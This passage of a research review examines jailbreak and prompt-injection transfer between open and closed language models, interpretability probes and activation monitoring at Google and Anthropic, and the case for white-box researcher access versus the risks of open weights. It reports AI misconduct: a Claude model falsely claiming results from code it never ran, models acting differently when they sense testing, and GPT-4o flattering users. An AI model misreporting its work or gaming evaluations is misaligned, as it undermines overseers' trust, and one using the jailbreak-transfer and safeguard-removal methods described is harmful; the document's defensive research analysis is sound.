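GPT-3.5 was much easier to attack than Claude 2, on which the ensemble worked for only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues say a likely reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer unusually well between models related in this way. A suffix that works on Vicuna might work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is partly a copy of it. The researchers suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether success rates rose.

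Distillation doesn't explain all the results in the table. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, and PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, even after accounting for the extra tries. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. They also noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to filter some requests before the model processed them, which could have lowered the attack's success rates on Claude.

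### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models, where no hidden filter could affect the results. They used GCG to make three suffixes on each of three sets of models: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna and Guanaco together. They then used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to classify the replies and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful ones.

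The suffixes transferred to some models, including Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. This happened even though the test was easier than the one in 2023, since the researchers tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used to find them.

Attacks transferred least well to the six models whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model to give replies that judges prefer. The other models had only learned to imitate good replies. To test imitation alone, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five safety benchmarks, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, much faster than it broke the original chat model.

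Suffixes found by searching on the six preference-optimised models didn't transfer reliably either. Those from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source model. Those found on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points, after searches of up to 24 hours. Suffixes that weak were unlikely to work on other models, so the experiment is limited evidence of how well a strong suffix would transfer between such models.

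Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of adversarial suffixes to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They treated both results as weak evidence because a company can block known suffixes or add filters without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had shown their findings to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their examples to stop working.

GPT-3.5 had also been through preference optimisation, so that alone can't prevent transfer. The most obvious reason for the exception is that Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

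### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes jailbreaks transfer between models. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

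To measure how alike two models were, the researchers recorded activations for 10,000 harmless prompts, about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_A$ is the full set of links between prompts and their neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ is the set for model B, the similarity is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

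Suppose the two models share 44 of every 100 neighbours. Each also has 56 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100. The measure compares only which prompts are close together, so it works even if the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

The 20 models form 380 pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. For each pair, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, then averaged the two directions. Strength always predicted success well when the models had very similar representations, but only sometimes when they didn't. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

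AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicts whether it transfers to the second, not how many prompts transfer. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts worked on the second model, but they were the 50 strongest on the first, the AUROC would still be a perfect 1. The correlation therefore shows that similarity makes transfer more predictable, but not necessarily more common.

A second experiment tested that more directly, and also tested the 2023 explanation for Vicuna. Three times, Angell and colleagues distilled one open model into another from a different family. They trained the student on the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals, to keep its safety training intact, but never on the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

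Distilling Gemma-2-27B into Qwen-2.5-14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, so they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new GCG suffixes optimised on the student.

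Training a student model on a teacher's ordinary replies was enough to make attacks transfer better, which supports the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The result also suggests that a company can't prevent this just by making its model refuse harmful requests, because the student doesn't need to see answers to them. All the teachers were open models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a closed model behind filters.

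Other evidence suggests that a suffix's success can depend on small details of a model. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on models from three families stopped working altogether on LoRA fine-tunes of the same models. The paper proposes a defence against suffix searches, so its fine-tuned models may not be typical.

### Tests on newer closed models

Older closed models are still easy targets. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix from Vicuna-7B worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026) used a generator trained on suffixes for Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The generator's suffixes worked on almost every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo and also transferred to GPT-4o. Vicuna wasn't one of the source models, so Vicuna's link to ChatGPT can't be the whole reason GPT-3.5 is vulnerable.

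GPT-5, released in August 2025, was much harder to attack than GPT-4.1. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), seven earlier jailbreak methods succeeded on 4.3% to 43.3% of requests to GPT-4.1, but on none to GPT-5. The paper's own strongest method succeeded on 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.7% to GPT-5. Testing only the earlier methods would therefore have missed that GPT-5 could still be jailbroken.

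The most detailed recent transfer test used prompt injections (hidden instructions) instead of jailbreaks. For *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr optimised GCG strings on Qwen3-4B. They kept only cases where the attack had worked at least once on that model, then tried the same strings on seven others. Some strings were optimised for one task and others for many:

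| Target | Strings for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

An attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the hidden instruction, such as sending an email, with the correct details. This is a different task from getting past a refusal, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023. Still, the strings transferred to a model in the same family that was nearly 60 times larger, but almost never to a GPT or Claude model.

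A closed model may still be vulnerable to other attacks when transfer fails. The same researchers also had a language model write injections in ordinary prose and improve them using GPT-5's responses. These worked in only about 5% of attempts, but the universal version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. Someone who can query the closed model repeatedly may do better with this method than by reusing a string from an open model.

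### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind provides the clearest case of a company adopting this kind of interpretability research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. One of their starting designs, a small neural network that reads activations, was of a type the circuit-breaker researchers had tested on Llama 3 in 2024.

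The main advantage of a probe is its low cost. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, and in these tests it was more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones takes far more computing resources, but real users may paste in whole documents. If a probe gives each of 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0, the average score is 2.5 in a 40-token prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is only 0.01, and the probe misses the request. A design that learned how much weight to give each token raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

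The researchers' solution, called MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of an average. A small network first turns the activation at each token $j$ into a vector $y_j$. The probe then scores these vectors in $H$ different ways, each with its own learned direction $v_h$, and adds up the highest score from each:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

This worked better on long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training examples to handle other kinds of input. Results improved further when a probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

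The probes had the same weakness as the defences tested on open models. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has therefore shown that probes are accurate enough, and need little enough compute, to use in a large closed product, but it hasn't shown that they can stop a determined attacker.

The researchers reused only the method. A direction from Llama would be meaningless in Gemini, so they had to collect examples and train new probes on Gemini's activations.

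### Reading and steering inside Claude

Anthropic has used similar methods to check whether its safety tests can be trusted. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour with real users. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes probing the model's internal representations of being tested, suppressing them, and measuring the effect on its behaviour, including in honeypot scenarios, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic taking the same approach with a 2026 model, looking for awareness of a test that the model never mentions and then trying to suppress it.

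Anthropic also monitors activations at large scale during reinforcement learning, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, the company used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating on a task. It flagged training transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its range and looked through them for worrying behaviour.

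Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a newer tool called a natural language autoencoder, which writes an explanation of the activation at one token. Another Claude model used this tool to look for differences between what Mythos 5.1 represented internally and what it wrote.

In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The explanations of its activations at that point described an invented account of an experiment. In a long emotional support conversation, the model behaved well, but the explanations described the conversation as an exercise that someone was grading, although nothing in it had mentioned grading.

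The first reading is easier to trust because the session record independently shows that the model had run nothing. The second has no such check, and a fluent explanation may still be inaccurate. Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so they don't show how common such cases are. The company didn't consider them signs of significant misalignment.

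The best evidence that steering works in a closed model is the emotion study described earlier, in which adding emotion vectors changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. Anthropic has also considered steering as a safeguard in a product. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026, said the company would limit the model's help with building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the methods as including "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", applied without telling the user. This list doesn't show how much Anthropic relied on steering in practice.

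Users objected strongly to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, says that within 48 hours Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also records that the company revised its description of these safeguards two days after launch. The episode provides little evidence about how well steering works, but it shows that a company steering a model for millions of people has to decide whether to tell them, a problem that researchers with their own copy of a model don't face.

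### How much the differences matter

Closed models are probably much larger than the models in most of this research, and many now reason before answering. But in the prompt-injection test, universal strings worked 22.3% of the time on a Qwen model that was far larger than the source model and had reasoning turned on, compared with less than 2% on GPT-5. Size and reasoning can explain only part of the gap, unless they matter much more in GPT-5 than in Qwen. Differences between the companies' data and training methods are a more likely cause, though extra safeguards around the closed models could also have contributed.

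These safeguards make failed attacks hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's September system card, classifiers can end a conversation or hand it to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests of the full system, cyber-related blocks sent the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, and blocks related to biology or AI research sent it to Claude Opus 5. The refusal an outsider receives may therefore come from a different model, so a successful attack is much more informative than a failed one.

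Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Outsiders can't tell how this mix affects refusal, so results from open models may not carry over. But open models also learn from public web text, and training on other models' text could make models more alike, as it did in the distillation experiment.

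Angell and colleagues also connect their results to the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on different data and tasks converge on similar representations of the world. Their measurements support only a moderate version of this. Similarities above 0.5, which would mean agreeing on about two-thirds of neighbours, were rare even among open models that all learned from large amounts of text. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but still low enough for a suffix to work on one model and fail on another. *SALSA* also attributes its transfer results to a structure shared across models, but the closed models it tested were old.

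The case for carrying over interpretability methods is stronger because they require less similarity between models. A probe or steering vector made from Gemini's own activations requires only that the concept correspond to some usable pattern in them, even if Llama represents the concept in a different direction. The Gemini probes and the Claude emotion vectors show that such patterns exist for at least some concepts in large closed models.

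It is less clear whether the more specific findings about refusal hold for closed models. The work on Gemini and Claude described here concerns cyber misuse, emotions, awareness of tests and similar topics. It doesn't establish whether one direction largely controls refusal in these models, or whether a suffix that works on them leaves the harmfulness signal intact. Only Google and Anthropic can run those experiments on their models, so outside researchers have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

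## Why does this research need the weights, and what can other access replace?

Most of the experiments described so far use a model's gradients, activations or parameters, which companies with closed models rarely let outsiders access. Researchers usually download an open model instead. A company could also run outsiders' experiments on its own servers and keep the weights private, but the best-developed service of that kind hosts only open models.

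### The argument for white-box access

The case for giving outsiders more than a chat window has four premises:

1. Some safety questions concern what happens inside a model, or how it behaves on the worst possible input.
2. Answering them takes gradients, activations or edits to the model.
3. Ordinary interfaces provide none of these.
4. Developers' own staff are too few, or have too much at stake, to be the only people who look.

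*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in detail. It is about audits, which are structured checks of an AI system, but most of its reasoning applies to research too. A language model accepts so many inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and no finite number of good answers proves that the model will never give a bad one. Good answers are also weaker evidence if the model can tell that someone is testing it, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

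One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor can compare a model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but can't try every question. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to. If no classifier could do this, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't pander to either group, because it would lack the information to do so. But auditors would seldom get this evidence. A model that reads "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation, and a classifier can fail because it is the wrong kind.

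Many safety questions don't concern a model's internals. For example, the right way to find out whether a chat service with all its filters gives dangerous advice is to ask it for some. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access, which works on any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows how the system behaves in practice.

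Researchers can also do more without gradients or activations than the argument suggests. Human testers typing into a chat window broke circuit breakers far more often than automated attacks that included GCG. Casper and colleagues agree that people write some of the most effective attacks, but note that white-box searches find different failures, such as unreadable strings that nobody would think to type. In the tests on models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities that a model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as probing its activations. But black-box methods can't replace a causal test of a mechanism. To show that a direction controls refusal, a researcher has to add or remove it inside the model.

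Ordinary interfaces to closed models mostly support only prompting. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 242 papers that needed the weights of open models with 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight uses. Five of these, including compressing and combining models, were possible only with the weights. Two more, fine-tuning and examining internals, usually needed the weights because closed models' interfaces offered little control. The eighth was prompting, and researchers did almost nothing else with closed models.

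Some of these uses, such as measuring how well hardware runs a model, have little to do with safety, so the count of eight overstates the difference for safety research. But examining a model's internals is central to that research. Miller and colleagues say companies limit their interfaces because of concerns about intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue. These are commercial reasons, and a company could decide to offer more access.

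It is harder to judge whether developers' own staff are enough. Casper and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to limit access, since an audit could reveal vulnerabilities or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They cite Google, which claimed while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argues that closed models also leave the field with too narrow a range of perspectives. Bau helped build a service for studying open models, so he isn't neutral.

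AI company staff produce a lot of influential safety research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post that used a language model to classify several hundred safety papers and posts, found that the leading AI companies contributed to 36.3% of those with known affiliations and 52.0% of the most cited. Outsiders still produced nearly two-thirds of the work with known affiliations. The history of the circuit breakers defense is a better argument for outside research, because the defense looked strong until people who hadn't built it attacked it.

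The argument supports letting outsiders work with a model's internals for some important questions. It doesn't show that the weights must be public, because outsiders could use gradients and activations while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

### What each form of access permits

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between a chat window and a full copy of the model. Grey-box access gives an auditor limited internal information, such as token probabilities. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any computation on the model but not copy its parameters. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

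The table applies a similar comparison to three experiments from earlier sections, and to two other things that researchers often want to do:

| Access | GCG | Reading vectors | Refusal ablation | Tracing behaviour to training data | Rerunning the same model years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Only with suffixes found on other models | No | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Slow search without gradients | No | No | No | No |
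| Fine-tuning interface | Only with suffixes found on other models | No | No | No | No |
| Supervised white-box access | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer shares the data | If the developer keeps the model |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fully open release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GCG can test a candidate suffix using only the probability of the target opening, which some interfaces could report. But they don't provide the gradient, which GCG uses to narrow down the candidates. Without it, the 2023 search would have had to draw candidates from a pool about 117 times larger, even with a vocabulary of only 30,000 tokens, and most of them would have been useless. The search is harder still if the interface reports only the few most likely tokens, because a model that is about to refuse gives the compliant opening a tiny probability.

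A fine-tuning interface lets researchers test whether refusal training survives further training. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite a study that used such an interface to remove a closed model's protections. But researchers can see only that the replies have changed, and can't check whether the refusal direction has weakened or the harmfulness signal has disappeared.

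Supervised access could reveal more than a public download does. A developer could show an auditor the training data and internal test results, which most open-weight releases leave out.

### Structured access to closed models

Structured access means letting people use a model through controlled channels that the developer can monitor and withdraw. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to give auditors white-box access without leaking the weights.

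The technical approach is a research interface that runs the auditor's computations on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

Such an interface can reveal the weights through the values it returns. Suppose a neuron multiplies an incoming activation of 4 by a secret weight and the result is 12. Anyone who sees both numbers knows that the weight is 3. Similarly, if a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, then 4,096 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs are enough, in principle, to work out every weight in the matrix. An interface that returned only a score, such as the dot product with a reading vector, would leak much less per request. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests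 and have someone adjudicate. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

One physical safeguard against leaks is to bring auditors to a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A legal safeguard is to adopt the kinds of confidentiality clauses, terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules that already govern financial auditors, who see companies' private records. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could bring the risk of a leak close to the risk that developers already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

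These safeguards suit an audit better than exploratory research. An auditor usually arrives with a list of questions. The researchers who found the refusal direction tried well over a hundred candidate directions in a typical model, then repeated the work on 12 others. For similar work, a company would have to approve many requests before anyone knew whether they would lead to anything.

Under other proposals, developers would release part of a model or a smaller related model. In a talk called *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper mentions split deployment, in which the developer publishes some layers and keeps the rest behind an interface. Researchers could record activations in the public layers, but they would need the developer's servers to compute a gradient through the private ones.

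*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring leading companies to publish small analogs alongside their closed models. As evidence, it counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models derived from Meta's LLaMA for work such as jailbreak defence and interpretability, and says that several of the resulting tools later transferred to closed models. This is good evidence that researchers will use small open models, but weaker evidence for analogs, because LLaMA wasn't a small version of a larger closed model. The proposal's advantage would depend on how closely the small model resembled the large one.

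Companies have put little of this into practice for closed models, at least in public. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. In October 2025, Miller and colleagues still found the interfaces too restrictive for detailed work on internals. Toh and Jain's September 2026 proposal would require structured access for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would cover the upper two of three tiers of AI systems, with regulators in charge of the tiers.

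### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows that remote white-box access can work. It offers researchers free access to large models. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and it has funding from the US National Science Foundation.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can run experiments on a model hosted on a server. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with NNsight, a free software library, specifying which activations to read or change. NNsight converts these instructions into a graph that records each operation and where it connects to the model's computation. The server runs the graph and the model together and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In the paper's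 example, a few lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which inverts the meaning of the model's output, producing "lie" instead of "truth".

Users can't access the stored parameters directly. Each experiment alters only its own run, so many people can share one copy of the model. Garçon, an internal tool that Anthropic described in 2021, gave the company's staff similar capabilities but needed a separate copy of the model for each user.

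Sharing matters because large models need so much memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. An eight-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one. On a researcher's own cluster, the time to load a model grows almost in proportion to its size, while NDIF keeps its models loaded and adds a roughly constant network delay. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the remote service was faster for models with three billion parameters or more.

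They also found signs that many researchers were sticking to weak models. They recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40% on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing gets 25%. The survey is two years old, and the small models that have since become standard are much better. Llama-3-8B scores above 60%. But stronger open models were already available when many of the surveyed papers came out, which suggests that hardware and engineering were part of what kept researchers from using them.

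NDIF makes large open models cheaper to study, but it doesn't currently give outsiders access to closed ones such as GPT or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically adopt the same system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

### Replication, comparison and shared tools

A downloaded model also stays available after its developer stops supporting it. To measure how quickly closed models are retired, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of particular models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of cases, the model's retirement date came before the paper's publication or within two years after it. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. These figures exclude unannounced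 updates to models that keep the same name, so the reproducibility problem is probably larger.

Safety experiments also become harder to reproduce when companies retire closed models. Wolfrath and colleagues list Claude 2 as retired in July 2025, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as due for retirement in October 2026. All three were targets in the 2023 experiment on transferring GCG suffixes. Anyone can still download Vicuna and repeat the search that produced the suffixes, but once a closed target is retired, nobody outside the company can check whether they work on it.

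A fixed model also makes mistakes easier to find. Cooney and colleagues had both a deception probe's code and the model it ran on, so they could trace an inflated detection rate to the way the probe set its alarm threshold. If the model had been closed and had changed in the meantime, they couldn't have told a coding error from a change in the model.

Open weights also let researchers run the same internal experiment on several model families. *Breaking Bad* (2026), which used interpretability methods to audit the safety of several models, found that steering changed the behaviour of some families much more easily than others. If the researchers had tested only one family, they could easily have mistaken its quirks for a general fact about language models. The study of jailbreak transfer across 20 open models needed activations from all of them, which outsiders could not have collected from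 closed models.

Newcomers can start cheaply. Miller and colleagues note that most models in their sample have 7 to 70 billion parameters and probably run on one GPU or a small cluster. Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had academic authors, although academics also publish more of their work than companies do. The research on the refusal direction began in mentoring programmes for people entering AI safety. It needed downloadable chat models and a few hundred instructions, and its method became standard in later studies of refusal.

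Researchers can also share tools built for a particular model. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its Gemma 2 models. A student who wants to know which features are active during a refusal can start from these instead of training new ones, which takes a lot of computing. They would be useless to someone who couldn't run Gemma 2 and record its activations. More general tools include TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing activations in transformers, and NNsight, which has a tutorial in the ARENA teaching materials. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, comes with code notebooks so that readers can reproduce its main findings.

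### What the weights leave out

The weights record the result of training but not the process that produced it. If a researcher finds a direction for flattery in a Qwen model, they can't tell from the weights alone whether it came from ordinary web text, from examples of good replies or from judges who preferred flattering replies.

Fully open releases allow two further kinds of work, both of which Barez and colleagues cover. Researchers can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with persona vectors. They can also trace a reply to the training data. OLMoTrace looks for long stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training text. A match shows where the model could have seen those words, but not that this text caused the reply, since the model might have produced the same sentence without it. Other methods use gradients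 to estimate how the model's parameters would have changed if the training data had been different. These methods come closer to measuring causation but take much more computation.

Documentation can also be sparse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, tabulates what the developers of popular open models reported about their safety techniques. For some models, including LG's EXAONE-Deep, every category filled in is marked "No Mention". The paper warns against using the table as a scorecard, since a developer may have used a technique without reporting it. But a researcher who finds that such a model refuses requests in odd ways can't tell whether to suspect its data filtering, its fine-tuning or neither.

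Researchers still have to pay for hardware, however open a model is. Lee and colleagues cite an argument that even the most open releases fail to spread the ability to do AI research and development, because that still takes data-centre-scale computing. This is true of training a large model from scratch, but less true of the work described here, much of which needs only enough hardware to run a small model many times. NDIF can help with larger models.

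### How much safety research relies on open models

The LessWrong post on safety and AI progress has the most direct figures. Of the 330 papers whose models the classifier could identify, 64.2% used both open and closed models, 25.8% used only open ones and 10.0% used only closed ones, so nine in ten used at least one open model. Among the 93 most cited, 72.0% used both and 12.9% used only open models. According to the post, this suggests that influential work benefits from a wide range of models. It could also reflect the larger budgets of well-known groups, which can afford to test more models.

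A paper can use an open model without needing its weights. One that sends the same prompts to Llama and GPT-5 counts as using an open model, although a chat window would have been enough. Dunivin's figures for science as a whole have the same problem. In the first half of 2026, open-weight families appeared in 87.2% of papers that used several model families and 44.0% of papers that used one. Dunivin attributes the recent growth in open-weight use mainly to the arrival of good Chinese models, which happen to be open, and warns against reading it as a commitment to openness.

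The amount of interpretability research is a better guide to how much research needs internal access. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and found that interpretability was the largest area of safety research, ahead of alignment training and adversarial robustness. Company staff can do this work on their own closed models, but outsiders who want to examine a language model's activations usually have to use an open-weight one.

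The LessWrong post also gives some evidence on whether it matters that open models trail the best closed ones. Only 2.7% of the 477 contributions it scored depended on capabilities or access found only at the frontier. In interpretability, 86.5% of papers got their main result with no model or with one well behind the frontier. But these figures cover only published research, so they leave out studies of closed models' internals that outsiders never attempted because they lacked access.

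## What are the risks of releasing weights, and how do they compare with the research gains?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor every use, and the developer can't take the model back. These risks grow with the model's abilities. Most of the research in earlier sections used small models that probably added little danger, so its benefits look well worth the risk. The case for releasing the most capable models is weaker, because a copy without safeguards could do more harm and few research projects need models that capable.

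### What developers lose control over

Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo refusal training by fine-tuning or editing the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make them harder to remove.

Users also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can make a model less safe. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

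In a November 2025 talk, Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found about 7,000 models that people had modified specifically to remove safeguards. The site hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models that July, according to Özcan and colleagues. The modified models are easy to find, but the count doesn't measure how much harm they do. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, and some users want one for writing violent fiction or because the original refuses harmless questions.

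Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result for ordinary users to download. Most people who want a model without safeguards therefore don't need to know how to make one.

A company with a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but the developer of an open model can't see what people do with it on their own computers. Developers can build identifying marks into the weights, but common modifications can erase them.

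The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children because the models run offline, with little chance of detection. The evidence on language models is thinner, partly because nobody can monitor open ones centrally, so a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety for them than for closed models.

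Closed models are also much easier to fix. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month by late 2025. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using and sharing it.

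Keeping the weights private doesn't remove these risks entirely. People have used companies' fine-tuning services to weaken closed models' safeguards, and someone could steal the weights. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that stolen weights would pose similar risks to released ones, possibly without the precautions a developer takes before a planned release. As of December 2025, they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights.

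### Publishing attacks

Research on open models can increase the risk by showing people how to defeat safeguards. Zou and colleagues published GCG in full, after telling the companies whose closed models it affected. They argued that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so they expected publication to do little extra harm in the short term. They thought the risks would grow as people used language models more widely and let them act on their own.

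One objection is that even if experts could have discovered the attack on their own, publishing the algorithm lets people with much less skill run it. Zou and colleagues asked why such a simple approach hadn't worked before, and suggested that earlier researchers had mostly been trying to fool text classifiers, where inserting gibberish proves little. If the attack was that easy to overlook, it might have stayed unknown for longer without their paper.

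Keeping the GCG attack secret would have left developers too confident in refusal training. The attack also gave them a standard test for new defences. Publication probably did more good than harm in 2023, when a jailbroken chat model could offer little dangerous help that people couldn't get elsewhere. That argument would be weaker for an attack on a model that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack by itself.

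Telling the companies first was less useful than it usually is in software security, where a company can fix a privately reported flaw before attackers find out. The companies could block the particular suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found, but the researchers said it was unclear how anyone could fix the underlying weakness. A developer also can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

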